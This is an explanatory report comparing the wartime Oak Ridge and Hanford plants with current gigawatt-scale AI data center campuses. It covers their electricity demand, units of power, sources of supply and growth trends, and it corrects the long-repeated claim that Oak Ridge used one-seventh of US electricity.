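# Power, land, cooling and workforce: Manhattan Project plants compared with gigawatt AI campuses

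## The plants being compared and the units that describe them

The Manhattan Project was the wartime program in which the United States built the first atomic bombs. Most of its money went into a few very large plants that made the explosive material: K-25 and Y-12 on a government reservation at Oak Ridge, Tennessee, and the reactors and chemical works at Hanford, Washington. People often compare that effort to the data center campuses AI companies are now building, the largest of which need about a gigawatt (a billion watts) of power in late 2026. *What you need to know about AI data centers*, a report from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks these campuses, calls the analogy "somewhat inapt" because a project of this size is much harder to keep secret. Whether that is right depends on what each kind of plant physically needs and how much of it is visible from outside.

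### What the wartime plants made

Natural uranium is almost entirely uranium-238. Uranium-235, the isotope the Oak Ridge plants were built to concentrate, makes up 0.7 percent of it, or about one atom in 140, according to *The Manhattan Project*, the Department of Energy's short history (Gosling 2010). Isotopes of one element behave identically in chemical reactions, so chemical methods could not separate the two. Their masses differ by a little over one percent, and every Oak Ridge enrichment plant used that difference repeatedly to separate them.

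The Army called the reservation the Clinton Engineer Works. K-25 enriched uranium by gaseous diffusion. Pumps drove uranium hexafluoride gas through thousands of porous barriers, and because lighter molecules pass through slightly more readily, the gas grew richer in uranium-235 from stage to stage. Y-12 used calutrons, separators in which large magnets bend a stream of uranium ions and the heavier ions follow a wider curve. A smaller plant, S-50, relied on convection in thousands of tall columns. It stood next to K-25's power plant, which supplied the steam, according to the Department of Energy's *K-25 Gaseous Diffusion Process Building*.

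By the spring of 1945 the three plants enriched uranium in sequence. According to the National Park Service, S-50 raised it to as much as 0.9 percent uranium-235, K-25 to 1.1, 7 or 23 percent as more of that plant came into service, and Y-12 to as much as 90 percent. The division of work is clearer from the amount of uranium-238 that accompanies each kilogram of uranium-235: about 140 kilograms in natural uranium, 110 at 0.9 percent, 13 at 7 percent, a little over 3 at 23 percent, and about a tenth of a kilogram at 90 percent. Once most of K-25 was running, it removed nearly all the unwanted isotope, leaving far less material for Y-12's calutrons, which could handle only small quantities. Y-12's product went to the laboratory at Los Alamos, New Mexico, for Little Boy, the Hiroshima bomb.

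The full chain ran for only a few months of the war. Y-12 started in the fall of 1943 and ran for about a year with no plant upstream of it. S-50 started in late fall 1944, and sections of K-25 had started by the spring of 1945. An undated figure for "Oak Ridge" is therefore nearly useless, because the site had quite different sets of machinery in early 1944 and August 1945.

Hanford made plutonium for a bomb and did not need Oak Ridge's enriched uranium. Its three reactors, B, D and F, irradiated natural uranium so that some of the uranium-238 turned into plutonium. Because plutonium is a different element from uranium, workers could separate it chemically. They dissolved the irradiated fuel in a series of chemical baths and extracted tiny amounts of plutonium, which also went to Los Alamos. The National Park Service lists three chemical processing plants at Hanford and a fuel works that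 made more than a million pieces of uranium fuel. The two sites' needs differed largely because Oak Ridge used large amounts of machinery and electricity to separate isotopes, while Hanford had to remove the heat its reactors produced.

### What an AI campus does

Epoch AI defines an AI data center as one or more buildings near each other (as a rule of thumb, less than 10 kilometers apart) that have a common hardware owner or operator and run hardware specialized for AI. This report uses "AI campus" to mean the same thing. The hardware consists of graphics processors (GPUs), mostly from NVIDIA, or custom chips such as Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium. The chips sit close together so that they can exchange data quickly. One standard NVIDIA rack, a cabinet a little over two meters tall, holds 72 GPUs and uses more than 100 kilowatts, about ten times as much as a rack in an ordinary data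 center.

A company uses a campus to train AI models, run experiments on them and answer users' requests. The campus's output is computation, delivered over fiber-optic cable. Epoch AI expresses a site's computing capacity in H100-equivalents, the number of NVIDIA H100 chips that would match it. Electricity is a loose guide to this number. Epoch AI's estimates for late November 2026 give Amazon's campus at New Carlisle, Indiana, 1,037 megawatts for its computers and 818,000 H100-equivalents, while the Stargate campus at Abilene, Texas, has 824 megawatts and 1,019,000 H100-equivalents. Abilene therefore has over 50% more computing capacity per megawatt, largely because the chips differ. Electricity was also a loose guide to output at the wartime plants. Nobody could have calculated how many kilograms of uranium-235 Y-12 produced from its electricity use without knowing what process it ran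 and how well that process was working.

### The reference cases and where they stand

Four wartime cases and five campuses cover the range.

| Site | What it made or does | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| K-25, Tennessee | Partly enriched uranium | Demolished |
| Y-12, Tennessee | Bomb-grade uranium | Wartime process retired; still a federal weapons plant |
| Clinton Engineer Works, Tennessee | The whole reservation: K-25, Y-12, S-50, the X-10 pilot reactor and the town | Wartime organization gone; now the city of Oak Ridge and federal land |
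| Hanford B, D and F reactors, Washington | Plutonium | Shut down; B preserved as a historic site |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | Amazon campus used by Anthropic | Operating |
| Colossus 2, Memphis, Tennessee | Campus of SpaceXAI, the AI arm of SpaceX | Operating |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | Oracle campus used by OpenAI | Operating |
| Hyperion, Richland Parish, Louisiana | Meta campus | Under construction |
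| Piketon (PORTS-Pike), Ohio | SB Energy campus with OpenAI as tenant | Planned; some land cleared |

Estimates for campuses listed as operating can change quickly. Within a few days at the end of November, Epoch AI's estimate for Colossus 2 rose from 946 to 1,246 megawatts, which moved it past New Carlisle into first place. That ranking is uncertain because the new estimate is only 1.2 times New Carlisle's 1,037 megawatts. In its *Methodology*, Epoch AI expects an estimate of computing power to fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80 percent of the time.

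Meta's Hyperion campus is under construction. Baeza Garcia (2026) reported in *Meta reaches $50 billion investment in 5-gigawatt Louisiana data center* that Meta raised the budget in July 2026 from $10 billion to $50 billion, for a planned 5 gigawatts. Two weeks later the campus had not opened, according to Crowe (2026) in *Northeast Louisiana seeing early benefits from Meta construction*. Hyperion was also not among Epoch AI's five largest operating sites at the end of November, the smallest of which had 636 megawatts for computers. Any part of Hyperion that Meta has switched on since the summer is therefore probably smaller than 636 megawatts.

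Piketon is at an earlier stage. SB Energy, a subsidiary of the Japanese conglomerate SoftBank, announced the project in March 2026. In August OpenAI (2026) agreed to take about 8 gigawatts of computing power there, with the first 800 megawatts due in 2028 and construction lasting through 2032. The agreement is conditional on infrastructure, permits, environmental reviews and financing. Satellite images from late October and early November showed cleared land near the first two building footprints but no foundations, according to *Route 23, Ohio*, an investor newsletter by Cape Fear Advisors (2026). In mid-November SB Energy halved the project area in its permit application amid concern over cultural sites, according to Forster (2026) in *Concerns about cultural sites lead to the downsizing of proposed locations*. The next day county commissioners approved a nonbinding term sheet, finalized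 at 1:30 that morning according to Salley (2026) in *Finalized at 1:30 a.m., approved the same day*.

The campus takes its name from the Portsmouth Gaseous Diffusion Plant, a Cold War enrichment plant for which K-25 was the prototype. How much of the campus will stand on the old plant's ground is less certain than the publicity suggests. OpenAI describes a project across private land and remediated federal land, but SB Energy's *FAST-41 Initiation Notice* requests federal permitting help for a project on private property next to the federal site. *OpenAI announces plans to lease much of a proposed data center campus* (Forster, 2026) notes that it was still unclear in August whether OpenAI's first buildings would go on the former plant.

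### Units and power measures

A megawatt is a million watts, and a gigawatt is a thousand megawatts. Both are rates, like a car's speed. A megawatt-hour is an amount of energy, equal to what a one-megawatt load uses in an hour. Seattle uses about 9 million megawatt-hours a year. Averaged over the year's 8,760 hours, that is 1,027 megawatts, or roughly one gigawatt.

Capacity is the most power that a site can use or a power station can supply. Peak load is the highest level reached in a given period, and average draw is the energy used in that period divided by its length. Epoch AI puts the average draw of AI data centers at 60 to 80 percent of capacity, because of idle time and maintenance. A campus with 1,000 megawatts of capacity therefore averages 600 to 800 megawatts and uses 5.3 to 7.0 million megawatt-hours a year. Capacity and draw are easily confused. Epoch AI lists Colossus 2 as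 "drawing 1,246 MW", though the number is an estimate of capacity. It also writes that Abilene will need enough electricity for Seattle, which compares a planned capacity of 1.2 gigawatts with a city's average draw. At 60 to 80 percent of capacity, Abilene would average 0.72 to 0.96 gigawatts, somewhat less than Seattle.

IT power is the electric power available to the computing equipment alone. Facility power also includes cooling, electrical losses, lighting and everything else on the site. Peak PUE (power usage effectiveness) is facility capacity divided by IT capacity. Ordinary PUE is the same ratio for energy used over a period, and it tends to be slightly lower because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for hyperscalers, the giant cloud companies such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better evidence. Under these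 assumptions, a site with 1,000 megawatts of IT power needs 1,200 or 1,400 megawatts in total.

A press release could accurately give different power figures for the same building, depending on which equipment it counts. Chips sit in servers that also contain memory, ordinary processors and networking gear, and Epoch AI treats chips, servers, all IT equipment and the whole facility as nested categories. It usually multiplies chip power by 1.74 to get IT power. A building with 100 megawatts of AI chips would then have 174 megawatts of IT power and 209 to 244 megawatts of facility power.

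Thermal power is heat produced per second, and its unit is also the watt. DuPont, the contractor at Hanford, designed each wartime reactor to produce 250 megawatts of heat. The reactors generated no electricity. Computer chips turn practically all their electricity into heat, so a campus that draws 1,000 megawatts of electric power also gives off close to 1,000 megawatts of thermal power. But a fuel-burning power station that is 40 percent efficient releases 2,500 megawatts of heat from its fuel to send out 1,000 megawatts of electricity.

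### Where the comparison goes wrong

Hanford's three reactors had a combined design output of 750 megawatts of heat, produced from uranium. That figure should be compared with the heat a gigawatt campus gives off. Comparing it with the campus's electricity demand is the crudest error, because the campus has to obtain its gigawatt from the grid or from generators. Hanford's own electricity use, largely for pumping cooling water, was much smaller. For electricity, the proper wartime counterparts are K-25 and Y-12.

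Many wartime totals for Oak Ridge cover the whole Clinton Engineer Works, which included a town as well as the plants. Planners designed the town for 13,000 people, and by the summer of 1944 it held 50,000. Reservation totals include its houses, shops and streetlights, while no estimate for Colossus 2 includes the homes of Memphis. Hanford's site also had towns, and Richland alone grew to 12,000 workers and family members. Electricity totals for the Oak Ridge reservation leave out most of the energy used by S-50, which ran on steam from fuel-burning boilers. A single campus is best compared with a single plant, and where only a reservation figure survives, it should be labeled as one.

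Then there is the habit of treating announced AI capacity as though someone had built it. Piketon has at least five sizes, depending on who is counting and what:

- SB Energy (2026) promises at least 10 gigawatts of new power generation.
- The company says this "results in" 8 gigawatts of IT power, the amount in OpenAI's lease.
- NVIDIA's initial credit support covers 4.25 gigawatts of IT power.
- The first phase, due in 2028, is 800 megawatts.
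- The capacity in operation is zero.

The ratio of 10 to 8 is 1.25, which is close to a plausible peak PUE. It may not be a true PUE, though, because generating capacity includes spare units for breakdowns and repairs and so is not the same as facility power.

Permitting and financing also lag behind the announced plan, which includes about 9.2 gigawatts of gas-fired generation. In August the project moving toward a state permit was a plant of up to about 2 gigawatts, and the federal permitting dashboard described two data center buildings, according to Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model*. Cape Fear Advisors counts 17 buildings in the full plan. SB Energy's November filing still listed the gas plants as neither financed nor constructed. The developer is also new to work on this scale. According to Four Points News' *SEC filings show that SB Energy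 is constructing a data center* (2026), it expects its first phase of data center revenue from about 50 megawatts of IT capacity at another campus, in Texas; Piketon would be 160 times that size.

The Piketon campus may still be built. Plans can grow or shrink after they are announced: Meta multiplied its Hyperion budget by five, while the developer Crusoe cut its Goodnight campus in Texas from seven buildings to as few as three or four. Epoch AI adds a planned site to its database only after construction has started and only if completion looks reasonably likely. That is a sensible threshold, and on the November evidence Piketon had barely met it. K-25 and Y-12 were finished, metered plants, so it is fairer to compare them with New Carlisle, Colossus 2 and Abilene than with Hyperion and Piketon, which show what companies intend to build.

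## How much electricity each plant uses

The Oak Ridge reservation used about 200 million kilowatt-hours of electricity in August 1945, its busiest month of the war, an average of 269 megawatts. Amazon's New Carlisle campus probably averages about three times as much. But Oak Ridge took a larger share of the country's electricity than any AI campus now operating, because the United States generated about a sixteenth as much then as it does today.

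### Magnets and gas pumps at Oak Ridge

Most of Oak Ridge's electricity went to Y-12. Each calutron needed current to vaporize and ionize uranium, high voltage to accelerate the ions, pumps to maintain a vacuum in its tank, and current for the magnets. A magnet pushes an ion at right angles to its motion, which bends its path without adding energy to the ion. All the power used to maintain a steady magnetic field therefore became heat in the coils, and operators had to keep supplying it whether or not any uranium-235 was reaching the collectors.

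According to Gosling, Ernest Lawrence's laboratory at Berkeley settled on a "racetrack" of magnets with 48 gaps and two vacuum tanks in each gap. When the first racetrack started up in the fall of 1943, Gosling writes, tanks leaked, magnetic forces pulled them out of line, welds failed and electrical circuits malfunctioned. A plant with such faults can use a lot of power and produce almost nothing.

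Most of K-25's electricity ran motors. Gas loses pressure as it passes through a barrier, so a pump has to compress it again before the next stage. Each stage enriches the gas only slightly, so K-25 needed thousands of pumps. Induction motors like those in the diffusion plants draw current partly out of step with the voltage, and the supply lines have to carry this extra current although it does no useful work. When the Army built K-27, an extension of K-25, the motor load was so heavy that engineers installed large rotating machines called synchronous condensers to correct the problem.

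That detail comes from the Army's own history of the project. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, commissioned it in late 1944 as a classified record. All 36 volumes are now public, some with passages removed, in the Department of Energy's *Manhattan District History*. In the volume on Oak Ridge's shared facilities, the Manhattan District (1946), the Army organization in charge of the plants, listed the loads that its supply system had to serve:

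| Load | Megawatts |
|---|---|
| Y-12 and its extensions | 200 |
| K-25 | 80 |
| Town of Oak Ridge | 23 |
| S-50 | 6 |
| X-10 | About 1 |
| Total | About 310 |

These are planning figures for December 1945, so they show the most power the Army expected each plant to need. Y-12 accounts for about 65 percent of the total and K-25 for 26 percent. The town's share is small in both the plan and the meter readings, which show that it used 6.9 percent of the electricity distributed at Oak Ridge from October 1943 through December 1946 (316 million of 4.6 billion kilowatt-hours). Oak Ridge's totals, which include homes and shops, are therefore only slightly larger than those of the plants alone.

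Demand grew from a few megawatts at Y-12 in 1943 to a maximum of 298 megawatts for the whole reservation in August 1945. The reservation used 200 million kilowatt-hours that month, an average of 269 megawatts over 744 hours. The summary at the front of the same Army volume gives 300 million kilowatt-hours, but this must be a mistake, because it would require an average of 403 megawatts, well above the month's recorded maximum.

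The long-run totals include the electricity from K-25's own steam plant. The Manhattan District labeled them "received and generated", meaning power bought from outside plus power made on the reservation. The August figure is for the "entire" works, so it should also include the steam plant, though its label is less explicit.

Soon after the war, the gas pumps at K-25 and K-27 probably became Oak Ridge's main electrical load. By December 1946, Y-12 had shut down most of its calutrons. The reservation averaged 212 megawatts that month, of which the town used 18. The remaining 194 megawatts is close to the 200 megawatts that the Army had expected K-25 and K-27 to need together.

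### The claim that Oak Ridge used one-seventh of US electricity

Colonel Kenneth Nichols, the Manhattan Project's district engineer, wrote in his 1987 autobiography that the completed works at Oak Ridge consumed nearly one-seventh of the electricity generated in the United States. Gosling's history for the Department of Energy repeated the figure. Cameron Reed's *Correcting a Persistent Manhattan Project Statistical Error* points out that the department printed it in several editions.

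Oak Ridge used 200 million kilowatt-hours of electricity in August 1945, about 0.9 percent of national generation. The claim of 14 percent is too high by a factor of about 16. Reed's *Kilowatts to Kilotons* uses old editions of the *Statistical Abstract of the United States* to put average national generation for 1943 to 1945 at 272.8 billion kilowatt-hours a year, or 22.7 billion a month. Because this is a three-year average, the true percentage for August may be slightly higher or lower, but no plausible monthly variation could raise it to 14.

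Nichols's figure would also have required nearly twice as much power as the Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), the federal utility that supplied Oak Ridge, could generate. One-seventh of national generation would have been an average of about 4,450 megawatts, and the TVA's total capacity in August 1945 was 2,507 megawatts.

Reed suspects that Nichols was thinking of Oak Ridge's share of TVA capacity. The reservation's supply capacity of 310 megawatts was 12.4 percent, or about one-eighth, of TVA's 2,507 megawatts. This is speculation, as Reed says, but it fits well. TVA's capacity had grown from 1,493 megawatts in November 1942, so it must have passed 2,170 megawatts, of which 310 is exactly one-seventh. Anyone who compared the planned supply with TVA's capacity a little before the end of the war would have got Nichols's figure of one-seventh.

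The corrected fraction compares two capacities, and K-25's steam plant could supply part of Oak Ridge's load, so the fraction does not mean that Oak Ridge took one-eighth of the electricity TVA generated.

### Water pumps at Hanford

Hanford used much less electricity. The three reactor areas had a connected load of 84.85 megawatts, according to the Manhattan District's volume on the site's operations (1946). Electric water pumps accounted for more than 60 megawatts of that load. Separate sets of pumps moved each gallon from the Columbia River into reservoirs, then to a filter plant, and then through the reactor.

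Connected load is the sum of the ratings of all the equipment wired to the supply. It is higher than the actual draw whenever some equipment is idle or running below its rating, and a site with spare pumps always has some idle equipment. The 85 megawatts is therefore an upper limit on the reactor areas' electrical draw. It leaves out the chemical separation plants, the town of Richland, and the work of pumps driven by steam turbines.

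Even so, the three reactor areas together could draw less than a third of Oak Ridge's peak load. One building at the Stargate campus in Abilene has an electrical capacity of about 147 megawatts, more than all three areas combined.

### From one chip to a gigawatt

An AI chip uses electricity to switch billions of tiny transistors and to move data between them and its memory. The chip needs a good deal of other equipment around it, and Epoch AI estimates a campus's load by multiplying upward from the chip:

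facility power = number of chips × server power per chip × IT overhead × peak PUE

Server power per chip is the chip's own power plus its share of the power used by the rest of the server. IT overhead covers the computing equipment outside the AI servers, and Epoch AI sets it at 1.14.

For a chip rated at 1,000 watts, a round number used for simplicity, Epoch AI's combined factor of 1.74 from chip to IT power implies that the server adds about 53 percent, bringing the total to 1,530 watts. Other IT equipment raises this to 1,740 watts. With a peak PUE of 1.2 or 1.4, the campus needs 2,090 or 2,440 watts of capacity for each chip. A one-gigawatt campus could hold between 410,000 and 480,000 of these chips, which would account for less than half of its power capacity.

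Abilene is a useful check because several kinds of evidence exist for it. Estimates from six sources range from 139 to 190 megawatts of facility power per building, and Epoch AI judged 147 the most trustworthy. About eight such buildings make up the 1.2 gigawatts planned for the site. Dividing 147 megawatts by a peak PUE of 1.4 gives about 105 megawatts of IT power per building, of which the chips use about 60.

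This calculation is reliable when the number of chips is known. Companies often keep that number private, so Epoch AI then estimates it from the cooling equipment visible in satellite images. It considers these estimates less trustworthy than estimates that start from a known chip count.

### The largest campuses today

The table below gives Epoch AI's late-November estimates of IT capacity for four operating campuses. The other two columns are based on Epoch's standard assumptions about peak PUE and average use, with Amazon and Microsoft counted as hyperscalers.

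| Campus | IT capacity (MW) | Facility capacity (MW) | Likely average draw (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 2, Tennessee | 946, later revised to 1,246 | 1,320 to 1,740 | 800 to 1,400 |
| New Carlisle, Indiana | 1,037 | 1,240 | 750 to 1,000 |
| Stargate Abilene, Texas | 824 | 1,150 | 690 to 920 |
| Microsoft Fairwater, Atlanta | 636 | 760 | 460 to 610 |

New Carlisle's average power draw is likely 2.8 to 3.7 times that of the entire Oak Ridge reservation in August 1945. Even if its IT capacity were lower than estimated by a factor of 1.4, and the campus used only 60 percent of its capacity on average, it would still draw about 530 megawatts, twice Oak Ridge's average.

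New Carlisle's facility capacity is about six times the 200 megawatts that the Army planned to supply to Y-12 alone.

According to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the record for IT power capacity at one AI campus has doubled every ten months since mid-2024, or grown about 2.3 times a year. Projecting this trend back from late 2026 implies a record of roughly 140 to 170 megawatts in mid-2024. No AI campus matched wartime Oak Ridge at that time, and the largest one probably overtook it during 2025.

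Computing capacity has grown faster than power. Epoch AI finds that the single-site record for computing capacity has doubled every seven months since August 2024, which is about a 3.3-fold increase each year. Together, the two trends imply that computing per megawatt at record-setting sites rises about 1.4-fold each year, mostly because newer chips are more efficient. More efficient chips have so far slowed the growth in electricity demand, but demand is still rising rapidly.

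Oak Ridge grew even faster, from a few megawatts to 298 in about two years. In April 1945 the Army expected to need 455 megawatts by the following January, but it cut those plans after Japan surrendered. But an individual AI campus can grow just as abruptly. New Carlisle went from no operating capacity in early May 2025 to more than a gigawatt within 19 months.

It is uncertain whether the ten-month doubling will continue. Starting from today's record, it would require a site with 2.1 to 2.5 gigawatts of IT power by about September 2027. In June, Epoch AI expected that in October 2027 the Goodnight campus in Texas would set the next record for computing capacity after Colossus 2, but its developer has since planned fewer buildings. Estimates for existing sites also change. In May, Epoch AI credited Meta's Prometheus campus in Ohio with the record, at 760,000 H100-equivalents. One of its late-November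 rankings left Prometheus out of the top five, although the fifth-place campus had only 637,000. Epoch AI must have either lowered its estimate or changed what it counts as part of the campus.

### Y-12's wartime electricity in campus days

Y-12 used just over 1.6 billion kilowatt-hours from November 1943 through July 1945, a period that ended a few days before the United States dropped Little Boy on Hiroshima. Reed took this figure from the Army's month-by-month record. A steady one-gigawatt load uses a million kilowatt-hours an hour, so it would use the same amount in about 1,600 hours, or 67 days.

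At its likely average draw, New Carlisle would take 67 to 89 days to use as much electricity as Y-12 did in 21 months. Y-12 averaged 104 megawatts over those months, about half its planned supply, because the plant was still expanding for much of that time.

Reed also calculates that Y-12's 1.6 billion kilowatt-hours were about 100 times the energy that Little Boy released. The bomb therefore released about 16 million kilowatt-hours, which a steady gigawatt load uses in 16 hours. Y-12's total leaves out the energy used by K-25 and S-50, which by 1945 were doing part of the enrichment for the bomb's uranium.

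### Shares of national generation

Oak Ridge used a larger share of the country's electricity than a gigawatt campus would today. The United States generated about 4.3 trillion kilowatt-hours in 2024, nearly 16 times the wartime average. A campus drawing a steady gigawatt uses 8.76 billion kilowatt-hours a year, or 0.2 percent of the 2024 total. Oak Ridge's share in August 1945 was 0.9 percent, more than four times as high. A more recent national total would barely change the comparison, because generation would have to fall to about 1 trillion kilowatt-hours a year for the campus's share to reach 0.9 percent.

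If a campus with one gigawatt of facility capacity uses 60 to 80 percent of it on average, the share falls to between 0.12 and 0.16 percent. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* equates a gigawatt with the power needs of around a million American homes.

One site would have to average about 4.3 gigawatts to use the same share of generation as Oak Ridge did. At 60 to 80 percent use, it would need 5.4 to 7.2 gigawatts of facility capacity, about two doublings beyond the largest campuses now operating. A site would reach that size in 2028 if the ten-month trend held. Of the two unfinished campuses described earlier, Hyperion would fall just short, averaging 3 to 4 of its planned 5 gigawatts. Piketon would exceed Oak Ridge's share if SB Energy built all of it. At 60 percent use, its planned 8 gigawatts of IT power would average 4.8 gigawatts before any cooling.

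AI campuses as a group already use a larger share of US electricity than Oak Ridge did. The 96 sites that Epoch AI tracks have a combined 15.1 gigawatts of IT capacity and 19.6 gigawatts of facility capacity. At 60 to 80 percent of facility capacity, they would draw an average of 11.8 to 15.7 gigawatts. Over a year, that would be 103 to 137 billion kilowatt-hours, or 2.4 to 3.2 percent of US generation, roughly three times Oak Ridge's share.

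That percentage is only a rough comparison, because the 96 sites are not all in the United States. At least two are in Malaysia, including DayOne's 473-megawatt Nusajaya campus, and removing the foreign sites would lower the American share. The list also omits many AI data centers. Epoch AI estimates that its database covers 46 percent of the world's AI computing capacity, with a 90 percent confidence interval of 30 to 79 percent. If power is proportional to computing capacity, the world total would be about 43 gigawatts of facility capacity, with a range of 25 to 65. This estimate is crude because older chips use more power for the same computing, but it agrees with Epoch AI's description of worldwide AI demand as tens of gigawatts.

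### How steady each load is

Oak Ridge's load was steady. The August 1945 average of 269 megawatts was 90 percent of that month's peak and 87 percent of the supply capacity. Both main plants ran day and night. K-25's pumps had to keep gas moving through a long chain of stages, and Y-12's magnets drew power whenever they were on. The Manhattan District listed a continuous electricity supply as a basic requirement of the whole works and connected the main substations to one another so that each had more than one source.

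Hanford's pumping load was smaller but harder to interrupt. Control rods could stop a reactor's chain reaction within about two and a half seconds, according to the Manhattan District. At that point the radioactive material inside still gave off about a fifth of the normal heat, which then declined slowly. Operators therefore had to keep water flowing after a shutdown. The site had steam-driven pumps and emergency water tanks in case the electricity failed.

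AI campuses typically average 60 to 80 percent of capacity, which is somewhat less steady than Oak Ridge's 87 percent at its wartime peak. Comparing Oak Ridge's busiest month with typical AI use slightly overstates Oak Ridge's steadiness. Within those averages, an AI campus's power draw can rise and fall within seconds, because the chips training a model all compute at once and then all exchange results at once. In an emergency, a company can cut its electricity use by pausing a training run and resuming it later from a saved copy. Pausing loses time and money, but it is far safer than stopping the pumps at Hanford would have been.

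## Where the electricity comes from

Y-12 relied on a public utility for power, while K-25, a few miles away on the same reservation, had its own power station. AI developers face the same choice, and some of the largest campuses use both. The equipment is similar either way. A generator produces the electricity, transformers raise its voltage for transmission, and a substation at the site lowers it before cables carry the power to the machines. A higher voltage delivers the same power with less current, which reduces heat loss because the heat lost in a wire rises with the square of the current.

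### Dams for Oak Ridge and Hanford

The TVA supplied Oak Ridge through 154,000-volt lines. Most of the utility's generators were at dams, including Norris Dam, a short distance upstream of the reservation. Norris has a capacity of 132 megawatts, according to the K-25 Atomic History Center's *Power House Area*. That is about two-thirds of the 200 megawatts the Army planned for Y-12 alone, so access to the whole TVA network mattered more than having one dam nearby. Y-12's magnets needed direct current, so motors running on the TVA's alternating current drove direct-current generators.

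The Army wanted at least 100 megawatts for its plutonium site, which ruled out much of the country. Hanford qualified because the Bonneville Power Administration, a federal utility, had a 230,000-volt line nearby. The line connected the Bonneville and Grand Coulee dams, so power could reach the site from either end. The Army ran its own 230,000-volt lines across the site, with a substation at each reactor area. Bonneville's staff called the site's demand a "mystery load". Coal-fired boilers at the reactors made steam to drive the backup pumps.

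The dams that supplied both sites were federal projects begun in the 1930s for other purposes. They had power to spare, or soon would, when the Army needed it.

### K-25's own steam plant

Workers broke ground for K-25's power station on June 1, 1943, before engineers knew how fast the plant's gas pumps should turn. An electric motor's speed depends on the frequency of its supply, measured in hertz (cycles per second). A simple two-pole motor can turn at up to about 3,600 revolutions per minute on the standard American supply of 60 hertz, 2,700 at 45 hertz and 3,900 at 65. A separate power station can supply a different frequency, which a utility cannot do for one customer because every generator and motor on its network shares the same frequency.

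The Army therefore built a station that could supply power at any frequency from 45 to 65 hertz, as well as at fixed frequencies of 60 and 120 hertz. Engineers varied the frequency until they found what suited the process. Every section of K-25 could run at the ordinary 60 hertz except one, which ran at 120. The variable supply was most useful during design because it let the Army start building before settling the pump speeds.

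The other reason for building a power station beside K-25 was reliability. If the plant's pumps stopped, gas of different enrichments would start to mix between the stages, and operators would have to separate it again. Overhead lines from a distant dam were exposed to lightning and sabotage. The station sent power underground by cable, first to a switch house and then through 13 conduits to the process building.

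Three coal-fired boilers, each designed to make 750,000 pounds of steam an hour, fed 14 turbine generators with a combined capacity of 238 megawatts. That was about three times the 80 megawatts the Army later expected K-25 to need. If full output required all three boilers, losing one would still have left about 159 megawatts, twice the expected load. The surplus was probably unintended, since the Army chose the station's size before the process design was finished. The boilers later also supplied steam to S-50.

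Trains delivered the station's coal to a yard that could hold 250,000 tons. That was enough for almost three months at full output, assuming the station burned about one pound per kilowatt-hour, a reasonable figure for a good plant of the time. Water for the boilers and condensers came from the Clinch River through a tunnel.

The first turbine was in service by April 15, 1944, ten and a half months after work began. The station could also draw power from TVA, which by 1960 supplied a significant part of the enrichment load. Workers had removed the boilers and turbines by 1967, and the buildings were demolished in 1995.

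### Grid power, gas turbines and diesel at AI campuses

New Carlisle is the simplest modern case. Amazon buys its electricity from Indiana Michigan Power, a subsidiary of American Electric Power (AEP), and the campus needs substations and backup generators but no power station of its own.

Backup generators at most large data centers burn diesel. Batteries power the computers while the engines start. A common generator size is around 3 megawatts, so covering all of New Carlisle's estimated 1,240 megawatts of facility capacity would take 414 generators, not counting spares. A 100-megawatt building would need 34, and running it for one day would take about 168,000 gallons of diesel, at roughly 70 gallons per megawatt-hour. Operators usually store enough fuel for a day or two, compared with K-25's three-month supply of coal.

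Stargate Abilene gets most of its power from the Texas grid. Its developer, Crusoe, also planned an on-site gas plant with ten turbines and a total capacity of about 360 megawatts. In 2025 the companies involved described the plant as backup and as a better option than diesel generators. It could supply 30 percent of the 1.2 gigawatts planned for the campus, enough to run two of the eight buildings at full power, so most of the chips would have to stop in a long blackout. An AI company can pause its training runs, but K-25's designers could not have accepted such a shutdown.

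Colossus 2 depends much more heavily on gas. Its owner, then called xAI, had already waited for grid power at its first Memphis site, where computers started up in the summer of 2024 but the TVA's board did not approve a 150-megawatt supply until November. For Colossus 2, the company turned to gas turbines on the site of an older power station just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. Large batteries help manage the rapid swings in demand that training causes.

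Developers build generation on site mainly because it is faster. A utility may need several years to add lines and transformers for a gigawatt customer, while a developer can install small turbines, often derived from aircraft engines, in months if it can get them. These turbines are less efficient than a combined-cycle plant, which uses the hot exhaust from one turbine to make steam for a second. They turn roughly 35 to 40 percent of their fuel's energy into electricity, while a combined-cycle plant reaches about 60 percent but takes years to build.

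Developers also build gas plants partly to reassure neighbors who fear higher electricity bills. In March 2026 President Trump called technology companies to the White House and asked them to develop their own generation alongside their campuses, according to CBS News' *Trump officials announce data center and gas plants*. Under the resulting Ratepayer Protection Pledge, developers are supposed to build, bring or buy new power, pay for the lines that deliver it, and keep paying for the power whether or not they use it.

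A site that is off the grid needs its own spare generators. A campus that needs 1,000 megawatts from 36-megawatt turbines, about the average size at Abilene, must have 28 running. To allow for two being repaired and one failing, it needs 31, which is about 12 percent more capacity than it uses. With 200-megawatt units, it would need eight turbines instead of five, or 60 percent more capacity. Small turbines are less fuel-efficient but reduce the spare capacity a site has to buy. A grid connection can reduce it further because thousands of customers share the reserve.

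Gas generation uses land close to the computers for turbines, exhaust stacks, a switchyard and the end of a pipeline, while a grid connection puts most of its equipment elsewhere. AEP Ohio plans to build 765,000-volt lines to Piketon on steel lattice towers 155 to 200 feet tall, along a cleared strip 200 feet wide, according to its *Piketon Area Improvements Project*. The strip takes up 24 acres for every mile of line.

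### The gigawatt plants of the 1950s

Gigawatt industrial sites have existed for about 70 years. After the war, the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC), which took over the Manhattan Project's plants, built two much larger successors to K-25. The plant near Paducah, Kentucky, opened in 1952. The Portsmouth plant, near Piketon, Ohio, started in 1954 and was fully running by early 1956. Both used gaseous diffusion, as K-25 had.

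Portsmouth's demand peaked at about 2,100 megawatts, more than the highest estimate above for Colossus 2's facility capacity, 1,740 megawatts. The load was steady. The plant used up to 18 billion kilowatt-hours a year, an average of 2,055 megawatts, or 98 percent of the peak. American utilities generated roughly 550 to 600 billion kilowatt-hours a year in the mid-1950s, so Portsmouth could use about 3 percent of the total, compared with 0.9 percent for Oak Ridge in its busiest month of the war.

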